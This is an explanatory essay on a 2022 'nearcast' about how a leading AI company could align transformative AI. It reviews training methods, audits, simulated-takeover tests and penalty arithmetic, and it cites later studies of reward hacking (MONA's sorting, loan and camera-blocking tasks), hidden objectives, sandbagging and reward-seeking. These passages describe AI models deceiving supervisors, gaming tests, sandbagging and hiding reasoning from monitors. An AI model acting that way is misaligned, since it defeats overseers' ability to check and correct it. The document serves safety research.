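# Eli Lifland's 2022 nearcast: how to align transformative AI if it is developed very soon

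## The assumed situation and what the company should aim for

"Discussing how to align Transformative AI if it's developed very soon" is a November 2022 essay on AI safety by Eli Lifland and a co-author, Charlotte. They ask what a leading AI company should do if it finds that it could build transformative AI within a year. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Alignment means getting such an AI to pursue what people want it to pursue. Lifland and Charlotte fear that if alignment fails, the result could be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

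Lifland is a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The essay uses only the first names "Eli" and "Charlotte". Charlotte is probably Charlotte Siegmann, an economist and former research fellow at the Global Priorities Institute, because the profile under that first name on the effective altruism site EA Forum links to a personal page with the full name. The essay appeared on 28 November on LessWrong (2022), a discussion forum where many alignment researchers publish. It was posted under Lifland's username alone, although the text opens with the word "Coauthored".

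The essay extends, and in places disputes, Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), published three months earlier, on 29 August. Karnofsky co-led the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy at the time. Lifland and Charlotte keep most of his framework. They warn that they would regret it if anyone took their text for a promising plan, and they expect many of its strategies to fail.

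### Why assume an early arrival

Karnofsky explains in *AI Strategy Nearcasting* that he turned to the method because he found it hard to say which actions would help. He thinks advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, but an action that helps under one theory of how things will go does harm under another. For example, funding a careful company so that it stays ahead looks good to someone who worries about which company builds advanced AI first, but bad to someone who worries about the race itself. Such questions are even harder to settle when the AI may be decades off.

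A nearcast answers a strategic question by assuming that the key events happen soon, in a world much like today's, which removes some of that uncertainty. Karnofsky adapted the word from "nowcasting", the practice of estimating who would win an election if it were held today, which is easier than predicting the actual result. He sees a nearcast as a starting point for asking how the advice would change if transformative AI arrived later. Thinking ahead is also most valuable for an early arrival, because people would then have the least time to think once events began. Repeating the exercise every few years would show how the conclusions change, although Karnofsky declines to call this a "great" or even a "good" source of feedback.

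He grants that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. One commenter objected that the name misleadingly suggests forecasting, since election and weather nowcasters have a record of success and get quick feedback, while scenarios about transformative AI have neither. The commenter proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection seems fair as a criticism of the name, but it applies less to the method, because a nearcast is a chain of conditional claims, and a reader who doubts the condition can still check the reasoning.

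### Magma and its deadline

The company in the nearcast is fictional. Karnofsky took its name, Magma, from an analysis by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, along with much of the set-up:

- Magma's leaders have good reason to think that they can develop transformative AI within a year. They have not done so yet.
- They would do it by "human feedback on diverse tasks". A single model attempts many kinds of task, and human judges reward it according to how they rate its work. Karnofsky's rough picture is a thumbs up or a thumbs down, repeated until the model is very good at earning the thumbs up.
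- Magma has more than 6 months but less than 2 years to take extra safety measures before there is much chance that someone else deploys transformative AI. It might have this time because it leads in money, algorithms or talent, or because its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is.
- Little else has changed. AI has many new commercial uses, but it cannot yet fully automate science, and economic growth has not passed 30% a year. Researchers still cannot say much about what goes on inside a model.

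Together, these assumptions imply a very fast transition from a familiar world to a radically different one. Karnofsky says this is a key way reality will probably differ from the scenario. He kept the fast transition because one large decision about whether to deploy is easier to think about than the twentieth in a series of small decisions, each about a system slightly more capable and dangerous than the last.

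Lifland and Charlotte also doubt the time window, in a list of research questions at the end. They suggest that Magma would have more than 2 years if the leading companies can cooperate. If the companies compete, they will also spy on one another, and Magma would have less than 6 months. Anything in between "might be unlikely". They attach no probability to this, but it matters a good deal because everything Magma does in the nearcast happens inside that window. The split may be too clean. Rivals about as careful as Magma could give it a year without any agreement, and a rival that steals Magma's methods still needs the computing power to use them.

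### How the training could produce deception

The whole nearcast builds on Cotra's analysis of why training by human feedback might not reliably give Magma what it wants. If this training were reliable, the company would have little to plan for.

Suppose a model is being trained to write software. A person describes a program, the model writes it, and a judge runs some tests, reads the code and gives a score. The code might quietly corrupt the testing environment, so that the program seems to work better than it does. If the judge misses this, the score goes up, and training strengthens whatever in the model produced the trick. If the judge notices, the score goes down, but the model could learn to avoid only the kinds of tricks that judges notice. Over many tasks, the highest scores may go to a model that can predict its judges' behavior very well, including what they tend to overlook.

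Better judges would shrink this problem but still leave the model's goals uncertain. A model might score well because it shares its judges' goals, because it wants high scores, or because high scores serve some other goal. These motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the model cannot escape correction. They lead to different behaviour once it has a realistic chance to seize resources and shut humans out, but training contains no such chance, or only imitations of one.

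Most earlier writing on alignment had started from abstract difficulties, such as how to formalize human values. Cotra started from a training method close to what companies were already using and reasoned about where it would lead. This makes her argument easier to challenge, since each step is a claim about how training works. The argument establishes that deception could arise through ordinary training, but not how often it would. Karnofsky summarizes the risk as "serious but not inevitable".

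### Action risk and inaction risk

Magma therefore has two ways to contribute to a disaster. Action risk is the risk that its own AI causes a catastrophe. The company might train a powerful system, set it to curing cancer or making money, and discover too late that the system had other aims. Karnofsky thinks such a system might need only free access to the internet to cause a catastrophe. It could exploit security holes, copy itself until there were about as many copies as people, and recruit humans to act for it. Inaction risk is the risk that another actor's AI causes a catastrophe because Magma held back. This risk may well be larger, since a company that goes ahead where Magma would not is likely to be less careful.

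Magma therefore cannot avoid the danger just by declining to build. Karnofsky's plan has three steps: align Magma's AIs, prevent or defend against the deployment of misaligned AIs by others, and deploy Magma's AIs. The last two overlap, because he expects Magma's systems to do much of the defending. They could find and close security holes before a hostile system exploits them, speed up alignment research that Magma then shares with competitors, help governments detect breaches of an agreement, or advise on strategy. The defence only works while Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe ones. Magma might therefore have to repeat the process several times, with more capable AIs each time.

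Lifland and Charlotte think that a different plan may be better. They begin from a distinction of Karnofsky's own. In the "competition" frame what matters most is who develops the technology. In the "caution" frame what matters most is that developers coordinate, so that nobody has to hurry. Karnofsky had argued that people overrate the competition frame, and the two authors ask what Magma would do if it took that seriously. Their version runs:

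1. Align Magma's AIs and test how well the alignment worked.
2. Stop misaligned AIs, probably with the help of Magma's own.
3. Help other trusted and cautious developers to align theirs.
4. Write agreements among the leading companies to deploy the most aligned AI together, whoever developed it.

Under the fourth step, Magma might shelve a fairly well-aligned AI because a competitor had a better one. It might also take its test results to policymakers as evidence for strict regulation. The authors do not think Karnofsky would object to any of this, and they present it as an option he had left implicit. They cite a parallel in OpenAI's charter, where the company had already promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that came close to the goal first.

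The authors see several obstacles to an agreement. Talk of one could prompt less cautious developers to speed up. Decision-makers care about prestige and will find it hard not to deploy, so the authors would like holding back to carry more prestige. The most serious obstacle is time. In a footnote, they guess that helping other developers and reaching agreements could take 1 to 36 months in the best 0.5 to 10% of scenarios. Magma has between 6 and 24 months, so even if things go unusually well, this work could take longer than Magma has.

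### The argument from luck

In the nearcast, Magma, the leader and presumably the more careful company, might hand the decision to a rival because alignment comes in degrees and depends partly on luck. An AI may never be honest, or it may be honest when its user wants it to be, nearly always honest, or verifiably honest. The result depends on a company's effort, but also on things like which research programme it happened to bet on, so the company that spends most on safety may not get the best result.

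They give an example in which Magma has a 10% chance of achieving ambitious value-alignment, which is alignment good enough that humanity could hand the AI full control of the future and get a flourishing one. A rival has a 4% chance. Magma finishes its work and tests the result. They write that in more than half of all cases, the test will push Magma's estimate of its own chance below 4%, and Magma should then prefer to let the rival try.

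Whether that is true depends on how good the test is. Suppose that 90% of aligned AIs pass it and only 10% of misaligned ones do. Magma's AI then fails 82% of the time, and a failure leaves about a 1% chance that it is aligned (0.01 ÷ 0.82). That is below the rival's 4%, so the argument holds. If the test is weaker, and 60% of aligned AIs and 40% of misaligned ones pass, Magma's AI fails 58% of the time. A failure then leaves about a 7% chance that it is aligned, so Magma would not give way. A test that is equally accurate on both kinds of AI has to be right about 73% of the time before a failure would change Magma's mind. Nobody knows whether a test of a very capable and possibly deceptive AI could be that accurate.

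The example is also a weak reason to let the rival go ahead, though it does support comparing AIs before deployment. An AI with a 4% chance of being aligned is a terrible thing to put in charge of the future, and a company whose own attempt has just failed would do better to press for nobody to deploy anything.

The essay's appendix makes the same point with a model in which alignment is a matter of degree. Each company's alignment is equally likely to fall anywhere within 0.5 of the resources it put in. Magma's resources are 1 and the rival's 0.75, so Magma's alignment lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the rival's between 0.25 and 1.25. The value of the future is the alignment of the deployed AI raised to some power, here 2, so that gains at the top of the scale count for more. The rival's AI is worth the average of x² between 0.25 and 1.25, which is 0.646. Magma's, before any test, is worth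 1.083.

A test with a factor of 2 halves Magma's uncertainty, leaving a range of 0.25 either side of a new midpoint, n. Magma's AI is now worth n² + 0.25²/3, or n² + 0.021. Magma is indifferent between the two AIs when this equals 0.646, at n = 0.791 (the published figure of 0.798 is a small slip). The new midpoint is assumed to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, so the chance that it lands below this threshold is 29% (published as 30%). With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, the threshold drops to 0.75 and the chance to 25%. The exponent matters because the rival's AI is still untested, and squaring gives a higher value to a wider spread of possibilities.

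The model has a more serious fault than the slip, because a test can lead Magma to believe something it had already ruled out. Before the test, Magma was sure that its AI's alignment was at least 0.5, but afterwards its estimate can have a midpoint of 0.5 and a range that extends down to 0.25. With these widths, the only test consistent with Magma's earlier beliefs is one that reveals whether the AI is in the upper or lower half of its original range. An AI in the lower half is worth 0.583, less than the rival's 0.646, so Magma would give way half the time.

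The repair strengthens the nearcast's conclusion, but the gain is small in some versions. The option of deferring to an untested rival raises the expected value of the future from 1.083 to 1.115, about 3%. If the rival takes the same test and the two companies deploy whichever AI does better, the expected value is 1.193, a gain of 10% over 1.083, and the rival's AI is chosen a quarter of the time. Most of the benefit comes from both companies testing and comparing results, which is closer to the agreement the nearcast proposes than to its example of Magma stepping aside.

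This assumes that each company's chance of success is independent of the other's. Companies that use the same training method, with similar judges and blind spots, will tend to fail together, so a bad test result for Magma's AI would be a bad sign for the rival's AI too. The agreement is most useful between companies that have used different approaches.

### The cooperative plan in 2026

The race between real companies has become close. On 17 November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both models were new that month. The ranking leaves out models the companies haven't released, but a lead of 6 months or more still looks optimistic, and a real Magma would have to rely on its rivals' caution for time. A close race also strengthens the argument from luck, because companies that put in similar effort have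 more to gain from comparing results.

Lifland has continued to work on the problem, co-writing *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and *How to pace the US frontier* in August. The closest example of a company like Magma holding back came at the end of November. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued.

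In December, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. If that is about right, a company that slows down alone gives up six weeks to delay those capabilities by less than a week, which is a strong reason to want the agreements in the fourth step. Anthropic's delay is not such an agreement. It changes when Anthropic trains its next model, but leaves open whether Anthropic would ever stand aside for a competitor whose AI had turned out better.

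## Building AIs that are safe enough to use, and testing them

Magma has to decide what it wants an AI to be like before it can deploy the AI or compare it with a rival's. Lifland and Charlotte call an AI desirable to the extent that it helps Magma reach its goals without doing harm. It could help by buying time, aligning a more powerful AI or building other useful AIs. The harm could be a catastrophe that the AI causes directly, or the spread of Magma's technical advances, which would leave everyone less time. An AI could therefore be desirable for one job, such as finding security holes, but much too risky for another, such as shaping the whole future.

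### Six properties and three designs

Karnofsky named four properties that would make Magma's AIs safer. Lifland and Charlotte add differential capability and robustness, which makes six:

- Differential capability (their addition): the AI is good at the particular things Magma needs from it.
- Value-alignment: the AI pursues the objectives that humans would want it to pursue if they fully understood its actions and reasoning.
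- Corrigibility: the AI lets humans change its objectives or shut it down.
- Honesty: the AI tells people what it believes.
- Legibility: people can easily follow the AI's reasoning.
- Robustness (their addition): the other five properties still hold in situations that nobody foresaw.

Karnofsky illustrates legibility with the example of asking an AI for a solar panel more than twice as cost-efficient as any existing one. The AI could reply with impenetrable code and step-by-step instructions for factory workers, and point out that its instructions have always worked before. A legible AI would explain the engineering well enough that a team of humans could work out the rest.

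He doubts that any known method would reliably train any of the four properties on his list. For example, rewarding an AI for accepting correction may teach it to accept correction only while it has no safe way to refuse. He would still train for all four, at least until the best supervisors can find no problems. But supervisors would also find no problems in an AI that had only learned to appear to have these properties, so Magma needs good tests as well.

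Lifland and Charlotte then describe three kinds of AI that could be good enough without having every property. An ambitiously value-aligned AI needs robust value-alignment and robust capability. It must also be capable enough to hold off misaligned competitors, and nobody must misuse it. A corrigible AI can have somewhat wrong values, as long as Magma knows this and can correct it. Humans or other AIs check on it continually and sometimes reverse what it has done. Honesty and legibility help by making it easier to see how wrong its values are. An oracle is an AI whose only goal is to answer questions as well as possible, and it needs to be honest and legible. Magma might use an oracle for alignment research on the way to something more ambitious, so Lifland and Charlotte suggest that Magma choose its end state first and work backwards.

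A company that wants ambitious value-alignment values honesty only as a means. An AI with the right values might sometimes do better to mislead its supervisors for their own good, and even one with imperfect values might usefully lie to hostile AIs or people. This seems right for a finished AI but risky as a guide to training. A supervisor who catches an AI lying cannot easily tell whether it meant well, so Magma should want honesty from any AI it has not yet learned to trust.

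The properties can also compete. If making an AI twice as legible made it 100 times less capable, the change might be a bad trade for Magma. The nearcast raises this concern only for less advanced AIs, and suggests that the trade-off makes no practical difference yet because existing companies invest so little in safety.

### Training the AI and looking inside it

Accurate reinforcement means rewarding the AI for what its supervisors would want on reflection, not for whatever impresses them. Karnofsky suggests that supervisors could get closer to this by breaking a long program into pieces small enough to check, having AIs argue about it, getting the AI to teach them what it knows, or putting far more effort into each judgement. Cotra argued that even perfect rewards would leave the AI's goals uncertain.

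Magma can therefore also search for unfamiliar situations in which the AI misbehaves and train it to do better there. One danger is that an AI stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that only resembled the intended one during training. The method rests on the assumption, which Lifland and Charlotte state but do not defend, that getting an AI to behave well in one new situation makes it more likely to behave well in another.

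Karnofsky supposes that Magma finds and corrects bad behaviour in the worst 1% of training cases, then in the worst 1% of those, and so on for five rounds. It has then dealt with cases that make up 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, of what training would produce. He warns that the risk after deployment could still be much higher, because a deployed AI will meet opportunities that no round of training included.

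Such training could lead the AI to treat every apparent chance to seize power as a trick, and so leave a real one alone. Or, if the AI understands its situation well enough, it might learn to tell which chances are tricks. Karnofsky would worry much less about this if researchers could simulate inputs that they cannot produce. His example was a text that opens with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had in 2022.

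Interpretability tools, methods for working out what goes on inside a model, could help Magma find new test situations, reward the AI for how it reasons, or even change its goals directly. In the most ambitious version, Magma would find the AI's representation of human values and point the AI's planning at it. However, rewarding the AI for how it reasons may only teach it to hide its bad reasoning from the tools.

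The nearcast proposes that Magma train the AI with tool A, which checks whether the AI's reasoning is acceptable, and use tool B only to examine the result. The two tools should work as differently as possible, so that whatever fools tool A does not also fool tool B. Karnofsky makes a similar case for using such tools mainly in testing. If training has never penalised an AI for its internal states, the AI has had no pressure to disguise them, unless it is capable enough to foresee the test. But tool B becomes less reliable with repeated use. If Magma keeps retraining until tool B finds nothing wrong, it is selecting for AIs that pass tool B, and it will need another tool.

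### Six ways to limit an AI

Magma can make an undesirable AI less dangerous from outside, with better cybersecurity, less autonomy for the AI and supervisors who are hard to manipulate. It can also limit the AI itself. Lifland and Charlotte sort the limits into six overlapping kinds and do not regard the list as complete:

- The AI makes plans but does not carry them out.
- It works only on a narrow task.
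- It follows constraints, such as "obey humans", instead of purely pursuing outcomes.
- It has less ability, for example because it knows little about its own situation or because Magma uses the previous generation of model.
- It is myopic, which means that it cares only about the near future.
- It reasons more legibly, for example because supervisors divide its task into steps and check each one.

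Every limit tends to make the AI less useful, and some may help only in combination. Myopia is probably not enough by itself, according to the nearcast, but a myopic AI with a narrow task might have less reason to deceive its supervisors or collude with other AIs.

Process-based AI belongs to the last kind. Supervisors reward it for plans or reasoning they approve of, and rarely or never for the results of carrying out a plan. Karnofsky finds this promising. Lifland, who gives his own view in this part of the essay, would rather experiment with AIs that only make plans, have narrow tasks, follow constraints, or know little about their own situation.

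### Rewarding plans instead of results

Karnofsky argues that cheating is easier to guard against if Magma rewards an AI's plans rather than its results. An AI rewarded for results can earn a high score by manipulating anything in the world that affects how the results look, and the world is too complicated for anyone to watch all of it. If Magma rewards plans instead, the AI can cheat only by getting a person to approve a bad plan, which is a much simpler process to watch.

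Lifland doubts that this is much safer. An AI rewarded for plans that look good to supervisors has a strong incentive to produce plans that only look good. The problem gets worse as AIs advance, because Magma will want to use them for tasks that its supervisors could not do themselves and can hardly check.

He also expects process-based AI to be much less capable, because much skilled thinking rests on intuitions that nobody can break down into steps. He says a million chess players rated 1500 could not be combined to beat one player rated 2800. In machine learning, bigger models with more data have usually beaten systems with explicit reasoning built in. He grants that showing its reasoning can make a less advanced AI better at some tasks, and he would use process-based AI in those cases.

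The chess example differs slightly from what Karnofsky proposes. The weak players have to find the winning moves themselves, while Magma's supervisors are more like players who only have to judge moves that a stronger player suggests and explains. With a good explanation, a 1500-rated player can understand many moves they would never have found. But they would also reject some of the best moves, so part of Lifland's objection still holds.

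In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later tested a method close to Karnofsky's idea. They wanted to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it, and they focused on cases where an early action sets up a later reward.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an AI to choose the action that maximises r + V, where r is the immediate reward and V is the total reward the AI can expect afterwards. MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") replaces V with A, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will turn out to be, made without seeing what follows. The AI can still learn to plan for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer, and training no longer rewards it for setting up a trick that would earn reward later.

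Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small settings, giving both the same feedback in each. In one, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which earned reward for passing those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to cheat. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

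In another setting, a model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, while their finances did so 70% of the time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.4 (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1). The ordinary model scored higher by describing the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference to its decisions. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still hid its use of nationality. The experiment therefore shows that the model used nationality covertly, but not that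 the monitor caused the model to hide it.

The last setting was a simple grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. An agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. In the published results, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time.

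This supports Karnofsky on an important point, since withholding rewards for results removed a kind of cheating that the overseer could not detect. But when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how the loan task turned out when a fixed copy of the model finished it, the hidden use of nationality came back. So checking each step is not enough if results still affect the reward.

The paper also concedes a good deal to Lifland. In its analysis, a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. One-step tricks also remain possible, such as writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. The researchers reply that people can usually catch one-step tricks more easily, as long as the steps are small enough to judge, but they present this as a practical argument, not a finding.

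They also expect MONA to make AIs less capable. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made a winning move that top players first took for a blunder. An AI trained with MONA would probably never have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it. But in theory, if approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each possible action, a MONA agent that always picks the best-rated action does at least as well as the expert. It could therefore surpass its supervisors, though perhaps not by as much as an AI that learns from results. The researchers do not recommend MONA for current systems, because they think developers can still find and correct cheating in those systems.

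All of this work used approval from an ideal or fairly reliable overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the grid with a model that had learned from examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. This is weak evidence for either side of the dispute, because Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. It had hardly learned to push a box, so it had little chance to learn to cheat.

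The disagreement depends on how large a step people can judge. The case for process-based training is stronger now than in 2022 for work that Magma can divide into steps supervisors understand. But Lifland's objection still applies to plans that no supervisor could evaluate, and the most valuable uses of transformative AI may involve such plans.

### Audits

However Magma trains its AIs, it needs to find out whether the training worked. Good tests would show which methods to keep and could persuade Magma to slow down.

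Karnofsky proposes "intense" and randomized audits. Magma would take work that its normal process had passed as safe, such as AI-written code, and examine it with 100 times the usual effort. It might also re-examine episodes from early in training with AI tools that did not exist at the time. If an audit found deception, Magma should conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn others, rather than just penalise the behaviour and carry on.

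Lifland and Charlotte take "intense" testing to mean that Magma spends a large share of its resources on testing and examines a few situations very thoroughly instead of many lightly. They tentatively agree with this, but are less sure about "randomized" testing, which they take to mean testing at unpredictable times so that the AI cannot prepare. They point to a simulated organism that survived random tests meant to constrain it because it had evolved to play dead some of the time. Magma's AIs would not evolve in a large population as that organism did, but a very capable AI might be even better at getting around randomization.

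Experiments with language models now give some idea of how well audits work. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high reward by illegitimate means and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it, and three succeeded.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried this on a larger scale, with an AI as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models to be much less willing to confess. The auditor questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best extra tool, which ran many varied prompts through the model and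 collected the results, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

Interpretability tools helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools, which is a bad sign for a plan that relies on tool B. The auditor was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger one might do better. But the task was also easier in some ways than Magma's would be, because every model had a hidden behaviour and the auditor knew there was one to find.

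Magma would also have to recognise when an AI is harmless. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in a similar contest about sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The human auditors could not reliably tell the harmless models from the sandbagging ones. Harmless models with odd habits, such as switching languages, looked suspicious, while some sandbagging models seemed merely weak. Training on a single correct example restored every sandbagging model to full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Magma would need much more accurate auditing than this before a failed test could justify letting a rival go ahead.

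Another problem with testing at random times is that a test's content can give it away, and leading models in 2026 often suspect during alignment tests that they are being tested. Magma still learns something important if such a model behaves badly, but good behavior shows only how the model acts when it thinks somebody may be checking. That would be reassuring if the model were equally suspicious in real use, which Magma would have to establish separately.

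### The simulated takeover

Another of Karnofsky's tests does not depend on fooling the AI. Magma puts the AI in a virtual environment where it is supposed to help some weaker AIs but could also seize control of everything. Magma promises to spend $10 million running the environment and then shut down both the environment and the AI, whatever the AI does. The AI would not be punished for a takeover, so if it wants power, it can take some now, which would warn Magma.

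The AI might still behave well so that Magma will trust later systems, in the hope that one of them takes over the real world and repays it. Karnofsky thinks this would be an unattractive gamble. He compares it to a case where humanity is about to build a utopia across the galaxy and finds strong evidence that it is living in a simulation. The programmers had wanted to train humans to stay on Earth, but they have promised to let the utopia run for at least millions of years. Humans could stay on Earth to mislead the programmers, so that a similar AI might one day escape and build something bigger in the programmers' world. He thinks we would probably build the utopia instead.

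Lifland asks what the analogy is supposed to prove. If building the utopia is irrational and humans would do it anyway, he sees no reason to expect a very advanced AI to make the same mistake. If it is rational, he thinks Karnofsky should show this by calculating the expected value of each choice.

A rough calculation supports Lifland's view for some AIs. Suppose that an AI values resources in proportion to their amount, and that a later AI with the same goals could seize $100 trillion worth, roughly what the world produces in a year. The $10 million on offer is a ten-millionth of that, so the AI does better by behaving well if this raises the chance of the later takeover by more than one in ten million. But an AI that cares only about what it gets for itself may as well take what the test offers, because it faces a shutdown either way and gains nothing from a successor's victory unless the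 successor rewards it.

A takeover in the test would therefore be a serious warning, while good behaviour would show much less. Lifland is unsure that his objection matters much in practice, because he expects only extremely advanced AIs to defeat the test. Karnofsky would run the test only on an AI that Magma believes is too weak to have a serious chance of escaping.

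## Using AIs to check other AIs, and penalising deception

Magma's staff will struggle to check work that they could not have done themselves, so Karnofsky wants AIs to do much of the checking, an approach he calls "checks and balances". Some AIs would look for deception in the work of other AIs, perhaps with access to their internal states, while others would search for security holes. An AI checking for deception only has to see the opportunities for deception that the other AI sees, and the two may think much alike, so it does not need to be cleverer than humans in general.

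He would make the AIs differ in size, knowledge and incentives. Magma might penalise some heavily for false alarms and others for missing a problem. A single warning from an AI with a good record could be enough to stop a plan, while warnings from unreliable AIs would matter only if there were many of them.

Karnofsky does not think this system has to be perfect, because even a small increase in the chance of being caught could make deception much less rewarding. For deception that is hard to detect, he suggests skewed reinforcement, or extra-large penalties for that behaviour. Lifland and Charlotte doubt that this would work, and their reply is one of three parts of the essay they recommend to readers short of time.

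### When a small chance of being caught is enough

They imagine an AI that compares the expected value of a good act and a bad one. Let d be the chance that supervisors catch a bad act, and f the chance that they mistake a good act for a bad one. An accepted act earns R and a penalised act costs L. Their formulas are then:

- Value of a bad act = (1 − d)R − dL
- Value of a good act = (1 − f)R − fL

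Supervisors may be wrong about d, the share of deception they catch. In the essay's example, they think they catch 50% of some kind of deception, so they double the penalty to make up for the half they miss. If they actually catch 5%, the expected penalty is 0.05 × 2, or a tenth of what they intended, which will not deter an AI that knows this.

But the formulas do not quite support that conclusion. Subtracting the bad act's value from the good act's gives (d − f)(R + L), so the good act is worth more whenever d is greater than f. The size of the penalty doesn't affect which act is better. Honesty would be the better choice even if supervisors caught only 5% of bad acts, as long as they wrongly penalised fewer than 5% of good ones.

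The formulas don't include the extra value an AI would get from successful deception. Lifland and Charlotte assume that an AI would choose deception if it could never be caught, so an accepted bad act must be worth more to it than an accepted good one. Suppose the bad act is worth 2 and the good act 1. With 5% detection, 1% false alarms and a penalty of L, the bad act has an expected value of 1.9 − 0.05L and the good act 0.99 − 0.01L. A penalty above about 23 deters deception because it makes the good act the better choice. Above 99, however, the good act's expected value is negative, and the AI would do best to refuse all work.

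With 4% false alarms, no penalty can both deter deception and keep honest work worthwhile. The penalty must now exceed 94 to deter deception, but honest work stops being worthwhile at 24. The highest false-alarm rate that Magma could tolerate here is about 2.6%, and this limit falls quickly as the reward for deception grows relative to the reward for honesty. If deception's reward were 100 times as large, supervisors who caught 5% of bad acts could raise only about one false alarm in every 1,900 good acts.

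Karnofsky is right that a small improvement in detection can matter a lot. With a penalty of 50 and 1% false alarms, raising detection from 1% to 5% lowers the value of a bad act from 1.48 to −0.6, while a good act is worth 0.49. But Lifland and Charlotte are right that this depends on few false alarms and a well-chosen penalty. Supervisors who think they catch half of all bad acts may consider a penalty of 2 sufficient, because it would make a bad act worth nothing. If they actually catch only 5%, the bad act is worth 1.8 and the good one about 0.97.

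Magma could do better by investigating each alarm before penalising anything. Suppose the investigation confirms 90% of correct alarms and 10% of false ones. Correct and false alarm rates of 5% and 4% then fall to 4.5% and 0.4%, and any penalty between about 22 and 249 works. The quality of the investigation therefore matters more than the size of the penalty.

The AIs that do the checking also respond to incentives. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to investigate other models for hidden behaviour. Under two simple scoring rules, it learned to invent alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. Results improved when a judge compared pairs of investigations and half of the training involved harmless models. The auditor's score for avoiding false alarms then stayed above 99%, and its audit quality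 reached 72.7, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. Low false-alarm rates therefore seem achievable, at least when researchers have planted the hidden behaviour.

### Whether AIs care about reward

A penalty deters an AI only if the AI cares about it, and Lifland and Charlotte point out that an AI trained with rewards may not want reward. The formulas would still roughly describe training, which strengthens the behaviour that earns more on average. But the prospect of a penalty would not restrain the finished AI in a situation that training had never covered.

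In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is reward-seeking.

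The researchers tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The researchers saw a similar trend on coding tasks, where the grader and the other authorities disagreed only about style, such as which quotation marks to use.

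Penalties might deter an AI like the late version of o3, which lied much less when it believed that lying would lower its reward. But its honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, so there is little reason to expect it to stay honest when it thinks nobody is grading. As Cotra warned, more accurate rewards may not remove the problem either.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model might see that it could rig its tests but do the work properly because it reasons that a grader would probably notice, in which case it is seeking reward without hacking it. Skewed reinforcement could easily produce such an AI, which would be useful to Magma as long as it expected cheating to be caught.

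In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This makes it harder to assume that all such training produces reward-seekers, though one failed replication on a different model does not refute the original finding.

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues give a mathematical account of why some traits become more common during training. They want to measure the pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. This matters for the nearcast because Magma trains its AI using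 human feedback on diverse tasks.

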